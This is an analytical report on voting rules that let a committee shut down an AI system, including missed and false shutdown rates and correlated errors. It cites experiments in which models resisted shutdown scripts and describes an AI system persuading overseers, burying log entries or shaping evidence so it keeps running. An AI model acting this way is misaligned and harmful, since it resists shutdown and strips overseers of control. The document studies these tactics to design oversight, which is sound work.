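# Letting any single overseer shut down an AI system

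## What the rule says and what it competes with

When several people oversee an AI system, they need a rule that turns their separate judgements into one decision to keep the system running or stop it. Suppose a company uses an AI system to manage its computer network and gives five people a formal say in whether the system stays on. One of them finds unauthorised changes in the logs and wants to stop the system. Before they vote, the system explains the changes to all five, fluently and in detail. Four accept the explanation, but the fifth still wants to stop the system. Whether it is stopped depends on how many objections the company's rule requires.

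Each of the five is an overseer, meaning a person or body with a formal say in whether the system keeps running. With *n* overseers, a stopping rule halts the system if *k* of them object. Most of the debate is about three values of *k*.

| Rule | Objections needed to halt (*k*) | With five overseers | Overseers a persuader must keep from objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one-stops | 1 | 1 | 5 |
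| Majority-stops | more than *n*/2 | 3 | 3 |
| All-must-stop | *n* | 5 | 1 |

The system keeps running as long as fewer than *k* overseers object, so a persuader needs *n* − *k* + 1 overseers who do not object, as the last column shows. If one of five overseers objects, only the any-one-stops rule halts the company's system.

When an AI system may argue for its own continuation, the rule's main attraction is that the system has to persuade every overseer. One who is stubborn or better informed can still shut it down. This advantage shrinks if a single argument works on all of them. Five overseers who heard the same misleading explanation may all make the same mistake, and in that case five vetoes protect no better than one.

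### When an overseer stays silent

People describe the any-one-stops rule in two ways. Some say the system may continue only if the overseers are unanimous, and others say one dissenter halts it. If there are five overseers and all of them vote yes or no, these are the same rule, since unanimity can fail only if somebody dissents. But an overseer may be ill or miss the email. If four vote to continue and the fifth does not reply, the system must stop under the first wording but may continue under the second, because nobody has dissented.

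Affirmative consent requires every overseer to say yes at each review, and the system halts if any of them doesn't respond. Under a standing objection, the system keeps running until an overseer stops it. The andon cord in a car factory, which any worker may pull to stop the line, is an example of a standing objection.

Lapses of attention have different effects under the two forms. If each of five overseers independently has a one-in-ten chance of not responding at a given review, affirmative consent will halt a safe system at about 41% of reviews (1 − 0.9⁵). Under a standing objection, the same lapses don't halt the system, but if only one overseer has noticed a danger, there is a one-in-ten chance that no one objects.

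The choice of rule also changes what a persuader has to do. Under affirmative consent, it has to get a yes from all five overseers at every review, and each of them may later have to defend that answer. Under a standing objection, it only needs all five to do nothing, so it doesn't have to convince any of them that the system is safe. It can recommend waiting for next week's report, bury a worrying log entry in a long summary, or let each overseer assume that a colleague is looking into the problem.

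In the United Nations Security Council, practice has moved from requiring each permanent member's consent towards letting each one object, without a change in the text. Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced on the United Nations' *Voting System* page, requires nine affirmative votes on matters of substance, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". That seems to require China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all to vote in favour. In practice, a permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to veto it may abstain, and the resolution passes if it gets its nine votes. South Africa argued that a Council resolution was invalid because two permanent members had abstained. The International Court of Justice, in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), replied that the rule had long been consistently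 interpreted to mean that a voluntary abstention does not prevent adoption. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a commentary on Council procedure, notes that without a veto, a resolution can pass even if no permanent member votes for it. Absence does not block a resolution either. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council in 1950 in order to block it, but the Council went on passing resolutions.

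A company that writes "all overseers must agree" and then treats an unanswered email as agreement has done the same thing, perhaps without noticing. The majority-stops and all-must-stop rules have a similar problem because they count votes to stop, so an overseer who says nothing helps to keep the system on.

### Why an AI system might argue its case

The usual reason to expect an AI system to influence a shutdown decision is that a system pursuing a goal is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, whether or not it fears being shut down. This is true of a great many goals, and philosophers call the pattern instrumental convergence.

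Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a highly capable chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could ignore an instruction to stop, for instance by opening a new chat window, or it could shape the conversation so that the person never gives the instruction. Voting rules are relevant to this shaping, but they do nothing about disobedience, which is a problem for engineers. Carey and Everitt also note that a system could make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do real harm, which would give a careful human good reason to leave it on.

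Persuasion of this kind can look like honest advice. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a definition of "shutdown avoidance" for judging a model's answers to a user who is thinking of switching off or replacing an AI system. In the bad answer, the model argues against the shutdown by citing the risks of transition, the money already spent, the loss of institutional memory or the users who depend on the system. An honest adviser might raise the same points, so an overseer cannot tell from the words alone whether the model is advising honestly or trying to prevent the shutdown.

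Researchers disagree about how likely current or future systems are to behave like this. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved theorems suggesting that agents which satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such results are weaker evidence than the people who use them suppose. He challenges the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that shuts down on request, and does not try to prevent the request, in situations where its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

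Thorstad objects to instrumental convergence on the grounds that staying on may serve one goal while harming others, that a system may also give weight to human wishes, and that a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. He also challenges Thornley's assumption that an agent cares only about what happens next and is indifferent to whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad adds a human request to the model. He argues that the request is evidence that something is badly wrong, and that an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent to defying it. He compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

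Thorstad also examines a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár (2023), who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Under that assumption, the agent is very likely to be disposed to avoid shutdown in situations outside its training data. The assumption also implies that an agent learns nothing about new cases from experience. He argues that this conflicts with how well current models generalise.

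The experimental evidence he considers comes mainly from Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that this instruction took priority over all others reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

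Thorstad gives four reasons for caution: the task involved no serious harm, the evidence comes from one study of one task, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by making the instructions even clearer. His third reason fits the runs with an explicit instruction better than the runs without one, in which three models resisted almost every time. Researchers who accept the convergence argument interpret the fourth differently. They think the models kept working because a shutdown would have cut short the task, as the argument predicts, and that a prompt that outweighs such reasoning in one setting does not remove it.

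*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a wider range of tasks by inserting requests to stop into recorded software work and logging 63,000 responses from seven models. Across three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on one set, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. In these runs, models could confirm that a request was genuine by checking a digital signature. In a smaller set of runs without that check, Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23%, so the low rates are partly due to a well-designed channel for giving the order.

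On balance, this evidence supports Thorstad's view that most current models usually stop when they receive a clear and credible instruction. But it gives an oversight committee little information about persuasion. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. Thorstad's reply to Thornley has a similar gap because it starts from a request that someone has made, and overseers whom a system has talked out of objecting never make one. His definition of the problem includes systems preventing requests, but he sets aside the wider question of manipulation and deception. A committee can therefore accept most of his criticism and still want a rule that works even if the system tries to persuade its overseers.

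### Consensus or unilateral authority

Section 8.3 of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) covers the control of a single AI system that serves a committee or a diverse group of people. By control, Critch and Krueger mean stopgap measures for when the normal ways of understanding and instructing the system have failed. They hold that overseers should keep the ability to shut down a powerful system in at least some circumstances. Shutdown might require full consensus among the overseers for some systems (the all-must-stop rule), while for others each overseer might have unilateral authority (the any-one-stops rule). They do not say which systems call for which rule.

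The case for sharing control includes an analogy with hiring, which leans towards letting a single objector decide. If one member of a hiring committee strongly opposes a candidate, the company typically rejects the candidate, partly because the opposition may reflect a wider problem the company would face. This reasoning holds to the extent that the committee represents the company's needs. For AI, it supports letting any one overseer shut down the system when each overseer sees risks that matter to many people besides the overseers. The argument is weaker when an objection reflects only one overseer's taste or private interest.

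In their main scenario, the Alpha Institute is worried about the risks that the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha gives Beta some direct control over how Alpha uses the technology, and gets similar control over Beta's use in return. The simplest mechanism they mention is a program that will not run until several users have entered their passwords, a software form of affirmative consent. Where cryptography alone seems too easy to attack, the parties could physically divide the components of a trained system between them.

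Critch and Krueger worry that overseers may shut down their parts of the system so often that it becomes useless, and hence not worth sharing. They expect this where there is widespread doubt or disagreement about whether the system is working correctly. They suggest research on making systems transparent and on settling disagreements among overseers, including by automated means, as possible remedies. But elsewhere in the report they warn that a service which pushes people towards agreement can produce groupthink, and that studying how beliefs change could yield tools for manipulating them. A remedy for too many shutdowns can therefore also be used to persuade overseers not to stop the system, and the rule that any one of them can stop it is meant to resist such persuasion.

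Their other worry is that if a society depends on a powerful AI system, whoever can switch it off can threaten to do so, and a malicious actor might gain access to the shutdown mechanism. They would give access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions and make it revocable if anyone suspects abuse. They also see this as a general argument against building systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. Forged orders are already a practical problem. Biyani and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no signature to check, stopped for 26 of 32 fake shutdown requests planted in files it read while working.

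### Missed and false shutdowns

A stopping rule can fail by leaving a dangerous system running (a missed shutdown) or by halting a safe one (a false shutdown). Critch and Krueger worry about false shutdowns, caused by either honest doubt or blackmail. A persuader who talks overseers out of stopping a dangerous system causes a missed shutdown.

A definition of good oversight can easily count missed shutdowns as errors and ignore unnecessary ones. Carey and Everitt call someone vigilant if that person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they should expect a worse result from letting the system proceed than from stopping it. The definition doesn't penalise unnecessary requests, so someone who always asks for shutdown meets it. Better information about what the system will do allows a person to stay vigilant with fewer requests.

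Training an AI system for safety can reduce its performance, a loss that Thorstad calls a "safety tax". Thorstad illustrates it with agents trained to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. In a simple grid game, where pressing a button gives them more time to collect coins, these agents choose at random between the short game and the long one, so they collect fewer coins than agents that always choose the long one. A stopping rule doesn't change training, but every false shutdown loses the work the system would have done in the meantime.

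The choice of *k* trades the risk of missing a dangerous system against the risk of halting a safe one. Any set of votes that halts a system under the majority-stops rule includes at least one objection, so the same votes would halt it under the any-one-stops rule, whether the system is dangerous or safe. How many more dangerous and safe systems the any-one-stops rule halts depends on how often individual overseers err and whether they err together. This comparison assumes that overseers vote the same way under every rule, but an overseer who knows that a single objection will halt the system may be slower to object than one who expects to be outvoted.

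## Missed and false shutdowns when overseers judge independently

Two probabilities are enough to calculate how often each rule fails. Let *m* be the chance that an overseer stays silent about a dangerous system, and *f* the chance that an overseer objects to a safe one. To begin with, assume that all overseers have the same *m* and *f* and err independently, so that one overseer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

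Suppose that each of the five overseers of the company's network-management system misses three dangers in ten (*m* = 0.3) and raises a false alarm in one of every fifty reviews of a safe system (*f* = 0.02). These rates are hypothetical, but they are similar to those of radiologists who screen for breast cancer.

### Error rates under each rule

Under the any-one-stops rule, a dangerous system keeps running only if every overseer fails to object, which has probability *m*ⁿ, here 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. The chance that nobody objects to a safe system is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of a false shutdown is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, here 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

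A rule that requires two objections also misses the cases in which exactly one overseer objects to a dangerous system. Any of the five could be that overseer, so these cases have probability 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴, or 2.8%, which brings the missed shutdowns to 3.1%. For a rule that requires *k* objections, the formulas are:

missed = Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *m*)ʲ *m*ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 0 to *k* − 1

false = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *f*ʲ (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

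Here *j* is the number of overseers who object, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* overseers from *n*. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used the same binomial formula for committees that accept or reject investment projects. They count approvals instead of objections, so their unanimity rule is equivalent to letting any one overseer stop the system.

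| Objections needed | Missed shutdown, per review | False shutdown, per review | At least one false shutdown in a year of weekly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-one-stops) | 0.24% | 9.6% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.38% | 18% |
| 3 (majority-stops) | 16.3% | 0.008% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 47% | under 0.0001% | 0.004% |
| 5 (all-must-stop) | 83% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |

Requiring two objections instead of one cuts false shutdowns by a factor of 25 but multiplies missed ones by about 13. Requiring a third prevents few additional false shutdowns, because they are already rare, and misses about one dangerous system in six. Requiring every overseer to object misses 83% of dangerous systems, whereas one overseer deciding alone would miss 30%. Many reactor protection systems use an intermediate rule and shut the reactor down when two sensor channels agree.

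A persuasive AI system raises *m*. If it doubles *m* to 0.6, the any-one-stops rule misses 7.8% of dangerous systems, the two-objection rule 34% and the majority-stops rule 68%.

With ten overseers instead of five, the any-one-stops rule almost never misses a dangerous system, but it halts a safe one at 18% of reviews. Adding overseers can reduce both errors if the rule instead requires a fixed share of them to object. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* for groups such as animals deciding whether to flee a predator. The required share has to lie between the share of members who react to a false alarm and the share who react to a real threat, which for overseers means between *f* and 1 − *m*. As the group grows, the share who object settles near *f* for a safe system and near 1 − *m* for a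 dangerous one, so a threshold between those values separates the two cases.

In the company's case, the range runs from 2% to 70%, so a majority-stops rule improves as the committee grows. When persuasion raises *m* to 0.6, the top of the range drops to 40%. A majority is now above the range, so the rule gets worse as the committee grows, missing 68% of dangerous systems with five overseers and 83% with 21. A company that responds to a persuasive system by adding overseers under a majority rule could therefore make itself less safe.

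Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) found in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* that pooling radiologists' judgements under a suitable rule both caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The gains levelled off at about nine radiologists.

### Repeated reviews

Overseers review a running system repeatedly, so a false-shutdown rate of 9.6% per review adds up. If each review has a false-shutdown rate *F* and errors are independent across reviews, the chance of at least one false shutdown in *r* reviews is 1 − (1 − *F*)ʳ. Over 52 weekly reviews, the any-one-stops rule is almost certain to halt a safe system at least once, and it does so five times on average. The two-objection rule halts a safe system about once in five years.

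False alarms also accumulate in medical screening. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed about three million mammograms from 903,495 American women. With annual screening, doctors recalled a woman who did not have cancer after 6.8% of three-dimensional mammograms and 8.2% of standard digital ones. The estimated chance of at least one such recall in ten years was 50% with three-dimensional mammography and 56% with standard digital mammography. The formula for independent reviews gives similar results, 51% and 58%.

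Ho and colleagues also estimated that women screened every two years had only a 36% to 38% chance of a false recall over the decade. Reviewing an AI system less often would similarly reduce false shutdowns, but a dangerous system would run for longer before anyone could stop it.

Repeated reviews also give overseers another chance to catch a danger they missed. Under the two-objection rule, the chance of missing a dangerous system two weeks in a row is 3.1% squared, or about 0.1%. That is lower than the 0.24% chance of missing it in a single review under the any-one-stops rule. So if it is safe to wait a week, the two-objection rule is nearly as protective and causes far fewer false shutdowns.

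Relying heavily on repeated reviews is risky because a dangerous system may do its damage before the next one. The calculation also assumes that overseers decide afresh each week, but someone who accepted the system's explanation last week will probably accept it again.

### How many objections should be enough

The best threshold depends on how common dangerous systems are and how many times worse a missed shutdown is than a false one. Suppose the system is dangerous at one review in 1,000. The any-one-stops rule and the two-objection rule lead to different decisions only when exactly one overseer objects, so we need to compare them only in those cases.

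The system is dangerous at 1,000 of a million reviews and safe at the other 999,000. Exactly one overseer objects at about 28 of the dangerous reviews and about 92,000 of the safe ones. If the company shuts the system down when only one overseer objects, it accepts about 3,250 extra false shutdowns for each missed shutdown it prevents. This is worthwhile only if a missed shutdown is more than 3,250 times as bad as a false one.

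The ratio is so high because the four silences are evidence that the system is safe. An overseer is 35 times as likely to object to a dangerous system as to a safe one (0.7 against 0.02). But each silence is about 3.3 times as likely if the system is safe (0.98 against 0.3), and four together are about 114 times as likely, which outweighs the objection. A vote of one against four therefore lowers the chance that the system is dangerous from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,250.

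If *d* is the chance that the system is dangerous, halting on a lone objection is best when:

cost ratio > ((1 − *d*) / *d*) × (*f* / (1 − *m*)) × ((1 − *f*) / *m*)ⁿ⁻¹

This is Sah and Stiglitz's condition for requiring unanimous approval, rewritten for overseers. The same reasoning gives the point at which two or three objections should be enough to shut down the system. The table shows the results for *d* = 1 in 1,000, with and without the effect of persuasion.

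| Best rule for five overseers | Cost ratio if *m* = 0.3 | Cost ratio if *m* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt on three objections | 0.25 to 28 | 0.33 to 11 |
| Halt on two objections | 28 to 3,250 | 11 to 355 |
| Halt on one objection | 3,250 to 372,000 | 355 to 11,600 |
| Keep the system off even if nobody objects | above 372,000 | above 11,600 |

When persuasion raises *m* to 0.6, overseers often fail to object to dangerous systems, so their silence is weaker evidence of safety. A lone objection then makes danger more likely than it was before the vote, and the cost ratio needed to justify acting on it falls to about 355. The ratio in the last row also falls. If a missed shutdown would be catastrophic enough, the approval of five easily persuaded people does not justify running the system.

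A company has to choose its rule before it knows how persuasive the system will be. Suppose it puts the cost ratio at 1,000. It should require two objections if *m* is 0.3 and one if *m* is 0.6. If it considers the two values equally likely, it should choose the any-one-stops rule, which is best at ratios above about 640. Doubt about the overseers' resistance to persuasion therefore favours that rule over a wider range of cost ratios than those above 3,250.

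The chance of danger matters just as much. If the system is dangerous at one review in 100, the ratio of 3,250 falls to about 320, and at one in 10,000 it rises to about 32,500. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, suggest estimating this chance from past cases with known outcomes and expressing the costs of both errors in a common unit. Few such cases exist for AI shutdowns, but Li and Hai also note that a plausible range of values may be enough, since one threshold can be best across the whole range. With *m* = 0.3, requiring two objections is best over a more than hundredfold range of cost ratios.

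Breast screening involves the same trade-off, but with far fewer false alarms for each real case found. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms. Two radiologists read each one independently, and either could have the woman recalled, which is an any-one-stops rule with two overseers. The second reader's additional recalls found 82 cancers and produced 530 false alarms, or about six and a half false alarms for each cancer. Coolen and colleagues considered this acceptable. A lone objection is more likely to be right here than in the company's case because nearly one woman in 100 had cancer and only one other reader had not objected.

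### Overseers of unequal skill

*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) gives the best rule for combining the votes of advisers who differ in ability. The rule weights each adviser's vote by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the adviser is right. It adds up the weighted votes on each side, then adds one term for the prior odds and another for the payoffs. An adviser who is right 95% of the time gets about three and a half times the weight of one who is right 70% of the time. Letting any single overseer shut down the system ignores these differences, so the least competent overseer can halt it as easily as the most competent.

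Nitzan and Paroush assume that each adviser is equally reliable whichever answer is correct. For overseers, this would mean that *m* equals *f*, so one objection and one silence would cancel out exactly. Suppose both are 0.1 and the system is dangerous at one review in 1,000. If one overseer objects and four stay silent, three silences remain after cancelling, each nine times as likely if the system is safe than if it is dangerous. Halting is then worthwhile only if the cost ratio exceeds 999 × 9³, or about 728,000. The case for acting on a single objection is therefore strongest when overseers often miss dangers but rarely raise false alarms.

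Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived a more general rule. According to Marshall and colleagues, it accounts for the prior odds, how bad each kind of error is, and differences in ability together. They add that it treats people's error rates as fixed, although in practice people become more or less cautious as the stakes change.

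The best threshold also depends on the size of the committee. Sah and Stiglitz showed that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the number should rise by less than the number of members added. The number of objections needed should therefore rise too. In the company's case, one objection offsets about three silences, so the threshold should rise by roughly one objection for every four overseers added. Letting any one overseer shut down the system can work well for a committee of five but poorly for a committee of 20.

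All these results assume that overseers simply report their own judgement. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) proved that when people who share the same aims decide by a qualified-majority rule, reporting their own judgement is rational only if no other qualified-majority rule would serve those aims better.

### When one argument silences everyone

The figure of 0.24% depends on multiplying five separate chances of silence. Suppose instead that, with probability *c*, a dangerous system finds an argument that silences all the overseers at once, and that otherwise they err independently. The any-one-stops rule then misses a dangerous system with probability:

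missed = *c* + (1 − *c*) *m*ⁿ

With *c* = 0.1, the any-one-stops rule misses 10.2%, about 42 times the independent figure, and adding overseers can't bring the rate below 10%. The two-objection rule misses 12.8% and the majority-stops rule 24.7%. The any-one-stops rule still misses the fewest, but its advantage over the two-objection rule shrinks from a factor of 13 to a factor of 1.25. The company would then gain more from making a single successful argument less likely than from lowering the threshold.

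The cost ratio at which a lone objection should halt the system rises only slightly, from 3,250 to about 3,600, because an objection from anyone shows that no argument has silenced everyone. Unanimous silence, however, becomes much weaker evidence of safety. If the overseers err independently, silence from all five reduces the chance of danger from one in 1,000 to about one in 372,000, but with *c* = 0.1 it reduces the chance only to about one in 8,800.

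Unanimous silence from a very large committee is even less reassuring. Each overseer raises a false alarm in one review in fifty, so at least one of 50 overseers should usually object even to a safe system. If none does, it becomes more likely that a shared influence kept them silent. Silence from all 50 is only 3.6 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe, compared with almost nine times for a committee of five.

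*Too good to be true* (2016) contains a similar calculation for police line-ups. In its hypothetical case, there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased in a way that leads witnesses to pick the suspect. Even if every witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, no matter how many witnesses there are.

Voting separately or in secret does not remove the errors overseers share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people who don't influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or worked in the same noisy room. In a large group of such people, the majority is right about as often as their shared circumstances favour the correct answer.

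An argument that works on everybody or nobody is an extreme case of correlated judgement. In Li and Hai's model, each judgement has a component shared by all voters and one specific to the voter, and *ρ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the proportion of the variation that comes from the shared component. They built the model for panels of AI systems that accept or reject proposals, after other researchers had found that language models often err on the same cases, but the mathematics applies equally to people. With *ρ* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.3, all five overseers stay silent on 5.5% of dangerous systems, compared with 0.24% if they judged independently.

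In this model, adding overseers under the majority-stops rule never reduces missed shutdowns below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*m*) / √*ρ*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For *m* = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.5, this limit is 23%, not much better than one overseer's 30%. Under the any-one-stops rule, missed shutdowns approach zero, because somebody in a large enough committee will resist the shared influence, but false shutdowns approach 100%. Whether adding vetoes can defeat a persuader therefore depends on whether some people would resist its best argument.

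Shared error harms some shutdown rules and helps others. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009), in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, studied juries in which every vote is equally likely to be correct and every pair of votes is equally correlated. At one voting threshold, the correlation makes no difference. More correlation makes a correct verdict less likely under lower thresholds and more likely under higher ones. When a system is dangerous, the any-one-stops rule needs only one correct vote, the lowest possible threshold, so shared error harms it most. Shared error helps the all-must-stop rule in this case, because overseers who think alike are more likely to object together.

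When the system is safe, shared error reduces false shutdowns under the any-one-stops rule, because false alarms that fall on the same review cause only one shutdown. As *ρ* approaches 1, all the rules behave more and more like a single overseer, with 30% missed shutdowns and 2% false ones.

The Dutch mammograms fit this pattern for both missed cancers and false recalls. By the end of the follow-up, 866 women had been diagnosed with cancer. The first reader had missed 29% of these cancers and recalled 2.4% of the women without cancer. If a second reader with the same error rates had erred independently, the pair would have missed 8% and falsely recalled 4.7%. The actual pair missed 19% and falsely recalled 2.9%.

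Part of the gap between 8% and 19% comes from cancers that developed after the screening, which nobody could have seen. Also, although neither radiologist knew the other's verdict, both were influenced by seeing whether the technician who took the images would have recalled the woman.

Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, calculated what would have happened in an earlier Dutch programme if any positive reading had led to a referral. A single radiologist detected 63.9% of cancers. Two radiologists and two radiographers together would have detected 76.9%, while referrals would have risen from 1.24% to 2.04% of women. Four independent readers, each as good as the single radiologist, would have detected about 98%. The readers in the programme were not fully independent, because the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion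 and the two radiographers gave a joint verdict. Members of many oversight committees probably don't judge fully independently either.

### How long a halt lasts

The cost of a false shutdown depends on how long the system stays off. A simple estimate is *s* + *vT*, where *s* is the fixed cost of stopping and restarting, *v* is the value of the system's work per day, and *T* is the number of days it is off.

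Suppose that the company's system does work worth $10,000 a day and that restarting it costs nothing. A one-hour halt costs about $420, so with *m* = 0.3 and danger at one review in 1,000, a lone objection should halt the system if a missed shutdown would cost more than about $1.4 million. If each halt lasts a week, a false shutdown costs $70,000, and that threshold rises to about $228 million. Over a year of weekly reviews, the company would lose about five hours of work under the any-one-stops rule in the first case and about a month in the second. The harm can grow faster than the length of the halt if other services depend on the system. For example, a hospital might cope without its scheduling software for an hour but not for a week.

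The harm from a missed shutdown also depends on timing. If a dangerous system does a steady amount of harm each day and the overseers can still stop it at the next weekly review, the missed shutdown allows roughly a week's harm. If the harm is sudden or irreversible, the next review comes too late to reduce it.

A company could therefore let any one overseer pause the system for an hour and require a second objection to keep it off for longer. One overseer's false alarm would then stop the system for only an hour. But if the overseers learn nothing during that hour, they will vote as they did before. The system will restart whenever only one of them objects, and the company will miss 3.1% of dangerous systems, just as it would under a two-objection rule. The pause helps only if somebody uses it to investigate, for example by checking the logs without relying on the system's own account of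 them.

How the overseers conduct that investigation affects how long the halt lasts. Sah and Stiglitz compare committees, whose members all evaluate a project at once, with hierarchies, which pass it from one level to the next. When both require unanimous approval, they can have the same error rates, but the hierarchy takes longer. If five overseers each need a day to decide whether a halted system may restart, they need one day working in parallel and up to five taking turns. If each day of the halt costs $10,000, taking turns could add up to $40,000 to the cost of every false shutdown.

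## When the persuader chooses what evidence the overseers see

So far, this report has treated each overseer's chance of missing a danger as fixed. But an AI system that supplies the evidence about its own safety can influence that chance. It might choose which tests to run, which logs to keep or what goes into the weekly summary. Economists model a similar problem, in which a biased persuader, such as a lobbyist or a drug company, designs the evidence that a group of voters will see. The voters know about the bias and allow for it. These models are about people and firms, so applying them to AI systems and their overseers is an inference.

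### One overseer

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a persuader who commits in advance to a test and then truthfully reports the result. The persuader chooses how often the test errs in each direction, and the audience knows these error rates.

Suppose an overseer thinks a system is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and will let it run only if at least 90% sure that it is safe. This threshold suits someone who thinks leaving a dangerous system running is nine times as bad as shutting down a safe one. Without any evidence, the overseer would shut the system down.

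A perfect test would keep the system running half the time, but the persuader can do better with a lenient one. The test should clear every safe system, since this keeps more systems running and also makes a clearance more convincing. Let *x* be the chance that the test clears a dangerous system. After a clearance, the probability that the system is safe is:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*x*) = 1 / (1 + *x*)

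This is at least 0.9 only if *x* is at most 1/9. The persuader's best test therefore clears a dangerous system one time in nine, and the system runs 55.6% of the time overall. No other test can get the system run more often, because the overseer's beliefs after the test must average out to the 50% they started from, so they can reach 90% at most 50/90 of the time.

Of 18 systems, the nine safe ones run, and so does one of the nine dangerous ones. That one does nine times as much harm as each safe system does good, so the overseer ends up no better off than if they had halted all 18. The persuader has eliminated the whole benefit of the test without lying.

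In general, *x* equals the odds that the system is safe divided by the ratio of the loss from a missed shutdown to the loss from a false one. If one system in 1,000 is dangerous and a missed shutdown is 10,000 times as bad as a false one, the persuader's best test clears about 10% of dangerous systems. If a missed shutdown is instead less than 999 times as bad, the overseer would run the system without any evidence, so the persuader has no reason to provide any.

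In Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example, a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By the same calculation, the prosecutor can obtain convictions 60% of the time.

### Several overseers with the same interests

*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) extended this approach to groups of voters. Each voter gains if the project is good in the way that matters to them and loses if it is bad, and some have more to lose than others. Everybody knows the voters' thresholds and how the evidence is designed, and no voter has any other information. A project that needs unanimous approval is like an AI system under affirmative consent, where any one overseer can stop it.

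If the project is either good for all the voters or bad for all of them, the persuader does exactly as well as it would against the strictest voter alone. Suppose five overseers need to be 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90% sure that a system is safe. A test that just satisfies the strictest overseer also satisfies the other four, so a dangerous system still gets through one time in nine. Fifty overseers who all needed to be 90% sure would give the same result, but adding one who needed to be 99% sure would cut the figure to one in 99.

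This is very different from the earlier calculation, in which five independent overseers who each missed 30% of dangers together missed only 0.24%. Requiring a separate test for each overseer does not restore that protection, because the persuader can make each test more lenient. If each of five independent tests clears a dangerous system 64% of the time, all five clear it about one time in nine. After one clearance, an overseer would be only 61% sure that the system was safe. But an overseer's approval matters only if the other four also approve, and five clearances make it 90% likely that the system is safe.

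Bardhi and Guo proved that when approval must be unanimous, the persuader does no worse if it has to run separate tests. It also makes no difference whether the voters see each other's results or vote in turn. In every case, a voter can reason as if everyone else had approved.

### Rules that need more than one objection

If all the overseers see the same evidence, a persuader needs to satisfy only as many of them as the rule requires, starting with the most lenient. *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (Wang, 2015) showed that if *m* approvals are needed, the evidence has to be convincing enough to meet the *m*-th lowest threshold. The table applies this to the five overseers above. Its last column gives Bardhi and Guo's result for a persuader who can send each overseer a different message.

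| Objections needed to halt | Threshold that counts | Dangerous systems left running, same evidence for all | Dangerous systems left running, coordinated private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-one-stops) | 90% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 85% | 18% | close to 100% |
| 3 (majority-stops) | 80% | 25% | close to 100% |
| 4 | 70% | 43% | close to 100% |
| 5 (all-must-stop) | 60% | 67% | close to 100% |

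When all overseers see the same evidence, letting any one of them shut down the system works better than other rules only because some overseers are stricter than others. If all five needed to be 90% sure that a system was safe, 11% of dangerous systems would be left running no matter how many overseers had to agree to a shutdown.

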